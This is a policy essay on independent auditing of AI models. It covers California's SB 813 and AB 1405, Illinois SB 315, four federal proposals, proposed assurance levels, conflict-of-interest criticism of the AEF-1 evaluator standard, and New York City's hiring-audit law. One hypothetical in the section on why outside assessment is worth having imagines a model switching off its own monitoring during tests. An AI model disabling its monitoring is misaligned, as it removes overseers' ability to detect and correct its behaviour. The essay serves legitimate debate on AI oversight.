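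An earlier version offered companies much more in return. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 bill would have had the Attorney General approve private certifiers. If someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage, a certificate would have created a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the court would have accepted unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The bill's sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*. The bill stalled that year, and Fathom's co-founder said the next version would change the legal protection (Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025)).

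Under the final law, the fact that a company has had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. The change affects what kind of assessor a company would want. Suppose the homework company faces $2 million in claims and expects to lose $1 million. If a certificate cut the expected loss to $400,000, it would be worth $600,000 to the company even if the certifier had barely looked at the chatbot. An injured student could try to show that the certifier was careless, but would first have to find evidence. When an audit is only one piece of evidence, the court can ask how the assessor did the work, and a careless audit should help the company less than a careful one.

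Oddly, the final wording makes the existence of an audit relevant but does not mention its result. A court would presumably ask what the audit found, and the student's lawyers could then use a bad result against the company. A company that expects a bad result therefore has a reason not to commission an audit.

The company being assessed may pay the assessor "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This prevents the company from paying more for a favorable result, but it can still hire a different assessor the next year. Market rates can also be too low to cover the cost of an honest audit, as they were in Gujarat. Assessors must report every year on their methods and any changes in their funding or governance, but the law doesn't require them to publish individual audits, or require a company to disclose that it tried another assessor first.

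A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). CalMatters reports that people will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors to the state. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

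California had tried and failed several times to make independent AI audits compulsory, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Business groups had objected that an AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no standards for audits and no way to discipline bad auditors. The two new laws address part of that objection by building the profession before anyone is required to use it.

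The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, which requires developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. State officials can see the full reports, and the public gets a summary on the developer's website. The auditor must describe any important departures from the law and disclose its own conflicts of interest, but the developer chooses the auditor.

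### Four federal designs

By 4 December 2026 there were three serious bills on advanced AI in Congress, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. A fourth proposal, which Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, leaked in October.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Who assesses the model | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
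| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Independent verification organisations | The government |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve a model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government staff working inside the developer | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked on 16 October; Anthropic has promised changes | Outside evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

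The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not formally joined the revised version that the Democrat Lori Trahan put forward. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported the original bill's outside reviews.

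The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that would have required large developers to hire a licensed organisation twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Each developer would have picked its own assessor from a list, and presumably paid it. The federal regulator would have received the results and could have referred problems to the Attorney General. But it would have published only combined findings, so a deployer could have seen how the industry was doing but not which of two models had done worse. The revised bill still relies on such organisations, though it may change these terms.

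Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give assessments more power by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues do not report several details of his bill that would matter greatly to a developer waiting to release a model: who would choose or pay the assessors, whether assessors would need a licence, what they would publish and whether approval would protect the developer from lawsuits.

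The SAFE AI Act would use government testers, which avoids the question of who chooses the assessor. It would also extend developers' liability to unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues mention no exception for models that have passed the government's tests, and they don't say who would pay for the testing or how much of the results the public would see. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time in AI development.

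Anthropic's draft puts the fewest conditions on assessors. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", which assumes that developers would choose and pay them. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, whatever its evaluator had found. This protection is different from protection against claims for damages.

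In its June policy framework, Anthropic had taken a position closer to the opposite, calling for standards for evaluators and for exploring both a licensing system and public or pooled funding. Anthropic also wanted evaluators to publish their reviews, including any disagreement with the developer about the risks. Anthropic has since said that it will revise the leaked draft's wording on state laws and address some other issues in later proposals.

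Licensing could protect a small group of approved AI assessors from competition, as the SEC's early list did for rating agencies. But a regulator can at least revoke an assessor's licence for poor work, whereas an evaluator that certifies itself has no official status to lose.

The White House has moved faster than Congress, setting a deadline of 31 December 2026 for developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors.

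### Why outside assessment is worth having

Developers know their own models best, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, acknowledges that privileged access can make self-assessment thorough (CDT, 2025). But self-assessment is less reliable when a result is ambiguous. Suppose a model seems to switch off its own monitoring in 3 of 1,000 tests, a week before the developer plans to release it. Staff could delay the release to investigate, or they could decide that the test was faulty. Even honest staff will find it easier to believe the test was faulty when their employer's income depends on that conclusion.

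Publishing more information would have limited benefits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. For example, a description of how a developer protects its model from theft would help thieves. Someone outside the company therefore has to examine the details confidentially and publish a report on them.

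Deployers can't each assess a developer's models themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models while investigating a single incident, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by the office of SB 813's author. If a thousand deployers each did work on that scale, they would use $400 million worth of access. They still couldn't interview the developer's staff or examine unreleased models, because no developer would give a thousand customers that access. One assessor with proper access can do the work once for all of them. But a mistake by that assessor would affect every deployer, which is a good reason to have more than one assessor and to check their work.

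The argument for compulsory assessment is that a company that volunteers for an audit can decide what the auditor sees, and the companies with most to hide can decline. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that audits must be mandatory and independent. They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards against which an auditor could fail a model. The revised FRONTIER Act has no such federal standards.

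A more serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure many of these risks well. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Making assessors independent doesn't solve this problem, but developers' own tests have the same weakness. The objection is therefore a better argument for drawing cautious conclusions than for letting developers judge themselves.

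### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for what an outside assessor should do. They want auditors to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and to examine the company as a whole as well as its models. Testing only the product on sale would miss problems such as a dangerous model that the company uses internally or poor protection against theft. The plan covers risks ranging from cyberattacks to chatbots that encourage self-harm.

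Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation. A level 4 auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier models, meaning models no more than a year behind the best. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

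These levels describe how rigorous an audit is, but they are easy to misread as safety grades. A company whose level 2 audit found terrible security could truthfully advertise that it had undergone a more rigorous audit than a competitor whose level 1 audit found nothing wrong. A deployer needs to know both the level and the conclusion, and a rule that required only "a level 2 audit" would reward the company whatever the auditor found.

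An audit can also become outdated within days if the developer changes its model. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding, withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold, and running automated checks between the larger reviews. This would address the kind of unannounced change that made Perspective's old toxicity scores misleading, provided the auditor still has access after the main audit ends.

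The plan would protect auditors' independence by making them disclose financial relationships with AI companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor, and people would face a waiting period before moving from an auditor to a developer or from a developer to an auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies.

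Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't require a different payment system before auditing starts. That is understandable when no pool of money exists to pay auditors, though a rule against shopping for auditors matters more while the developer is still the customer. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their experience is useful for designing audits, but their organisations might get more auditing work if the plan succeeded.

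### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has already written its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest, partly by answering a checklist.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a blog post of 3 December, argues that the checklist misses many of the conflicts that matter. It covers evaluators who work for the developer during the evaluation, but not those who resigned from the developer last month or are negotiating a job there. Scientific journals commonly ask about past conflicts as well, and *PNAS*, which he cites, covers the previous 48 months.

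Bak-Coleman describes a member of a METR team assessing Anthropic who was in talks about a job there, though the checklist answer about simultaneous employment was still "No". Another person left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not show the earlier job. Bak-Coleman does not show that either tie changed a finding. His source for the first case is METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have revealed more than the checklist required, but a reader who looked only at the "No" would have been misled. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could also cover job talks, even though no question on the checklist mentions them.

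A job offer is a harder conflict of interest to remove than a fee, because it rewards the individual evaluator rather than the organisation. An evaluator whose organisation is paid from an independent pool could still hope for a much larger salary at the company being judged. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would help, but they would also make evaluators harder to recruit, since much of the relevant experience is inside a few AI companies.

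Bak-Coleman raises a similar problem about investors. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its assessors would be Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not by itself bar the arrangement. The worry here is that Goodfire would grade OpenAI too harshly. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and disclosure may be enough when the stake is small. It is harder to defend a rule that forbids control by the assessed company but does not expressly forbid control by its main competitor.

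Access may be the developer's strongest means of influence. An evaluator that needs permission to test the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, even if the developer has never paid it. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this, and he is right that a code for evaluators has little power over whom developers invite. METR depended on OpenAI in a related way when it investigated the incident mentioned above, because OpenAI provided the $400,000 of model access for free. A law could remove part of the pressure by giving assessors a right of access, as the June draft of the FRONTIER Act did. But the pressure would remain if the developer could give that right to a different assessor next time.

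People involved in the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman after an earlier post and pointed him to AEF-1 as evidence of their independence rules, but he read it as further evidence of the problem. A fairer view is that AEF-1 reveals some conflicts that evaluators might otherwise keep private, but its checklist is too narrow for a regulator to copy into law.

### What happened in New York City

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The federal bills might struggle to avoid the second problem, because an audit that concentrates on catastrophic risks could clear the model behind the homework chatbot without anyone checking whether the chatbot ridicules students.

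CDT's main cautionary example is New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools. Since July 2023, employers that use such tools have had to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, post the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law created a market for AI audits in one of the world's largest cities, so it provides rare evidence of what companies do when they have to buy an audit.

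Few of them appear to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice for applicants. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found only around 20 employers in the city that had published an audit, and concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

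Some of the hundreds of employers with missing reports may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition, so the missing reports don't prove that these employers broke the law. CDT argues that the city made the law too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), written by a law firm that advises employers, calls the question of whether a tool is covered "highly fact-specific". An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether an employer judged its tool exempt after careful analysis or because it was convenient.

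The law also gave employers little incentive to have their tools audited. As the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, an employer could keep using a biased tool as long as it published the audit results. An employer with a fair tool gained little from an audit, while one with a biased tool would have had to disclose the bias to applicants, some of whom might sue, so it had a strong reason to argue that the law didn't apply. Publishing audit results can discipline a company only if the company can't avoid the audit.

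DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement after a critical official review of the city's work, and this may bring more audits. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted a year could cost almost $550,000. That is enough to make an employer buy an audit, but it would not make the employer replace a biased tool, because the penalty is for failing to audit and disclose. A better law would define the covered tools by what they do, require employers to register them even when they claim an exemption, and set out what must happen after a bad result.

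### Judging the designs

A law can also give assessors too much weight, so that a favourable finding becomes a regulatory licence of the kind Partnoy described. The danger is greatest where the developer can choose its assessor.

The main risk in the MONITOR Act is that developers will choose lenient assessors to release their models sooner. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $5 million a day, and a strict assessor needs 60 days to approve it while a lenient one needs 20. Choosing the lenient assessor is worth $200 million in earlier sales, so even a large difference in fees would hardly matter. Approval before release protects the public more than an audit that a developer can ignore, but only if someone other than the developer assigns the assessor, or if officials make a real decision of their own after reading the assessment.

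The SAFE AI Act meets that criterion, because the developer can't replace a government tester with a more agreeable one. Its testers may still face pressure from politicians who want the country's AI companies to move quickly, and the government would have to compete with those companies for staff. These are real problems, but neither lets a developer get an easier test by shopping around.

If the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the hiring terms of the June draft, developers will still choose their own assessors. The Act would limit the harm from this, because assessors could lose their licences and the regulator would see their results. It would be a large improvement if the regulator also assigned assessors at random and collected the fees itself. This would require few other changes to the bill, since the regulator would already have a list of licensed organisations.

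Anthropic's leaked draft does worst on how the evaluator is chosen. It does better on how much a developer gains from a favourable report, because a court would decide "without deference" to the evaluator whether to block a model. Neither a favourable nor an unfavourable report would settle the matter. The developer would need a completed audit to satisfy the law but would have little legal reason to care whether the audit was good, so it could use the cheapest evaluator.

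California's 2025 proposal was more dangerous because it would have let a company opt into certification and gain a presumption in its favor in court. The 2026 law keeps certification voluntary but reduces the legal benefit. For now, a company has little to gain from a worthless audit, so its choice of auditor is less harmful.

That could change without another vote in the legislature. A school district might decide to buy only chatbots that a state-recognised organisation has audited, and an insurer might offer a discount for such an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their own purchasing rules. Each step is reasonable, and each would make the audit worth more to the company that chooses the auditor. The Government Operations Agency could prepare for this by using the criteria it must write by 2028 to require recognised organisations to report every audit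 that a client cancelled or kept private.
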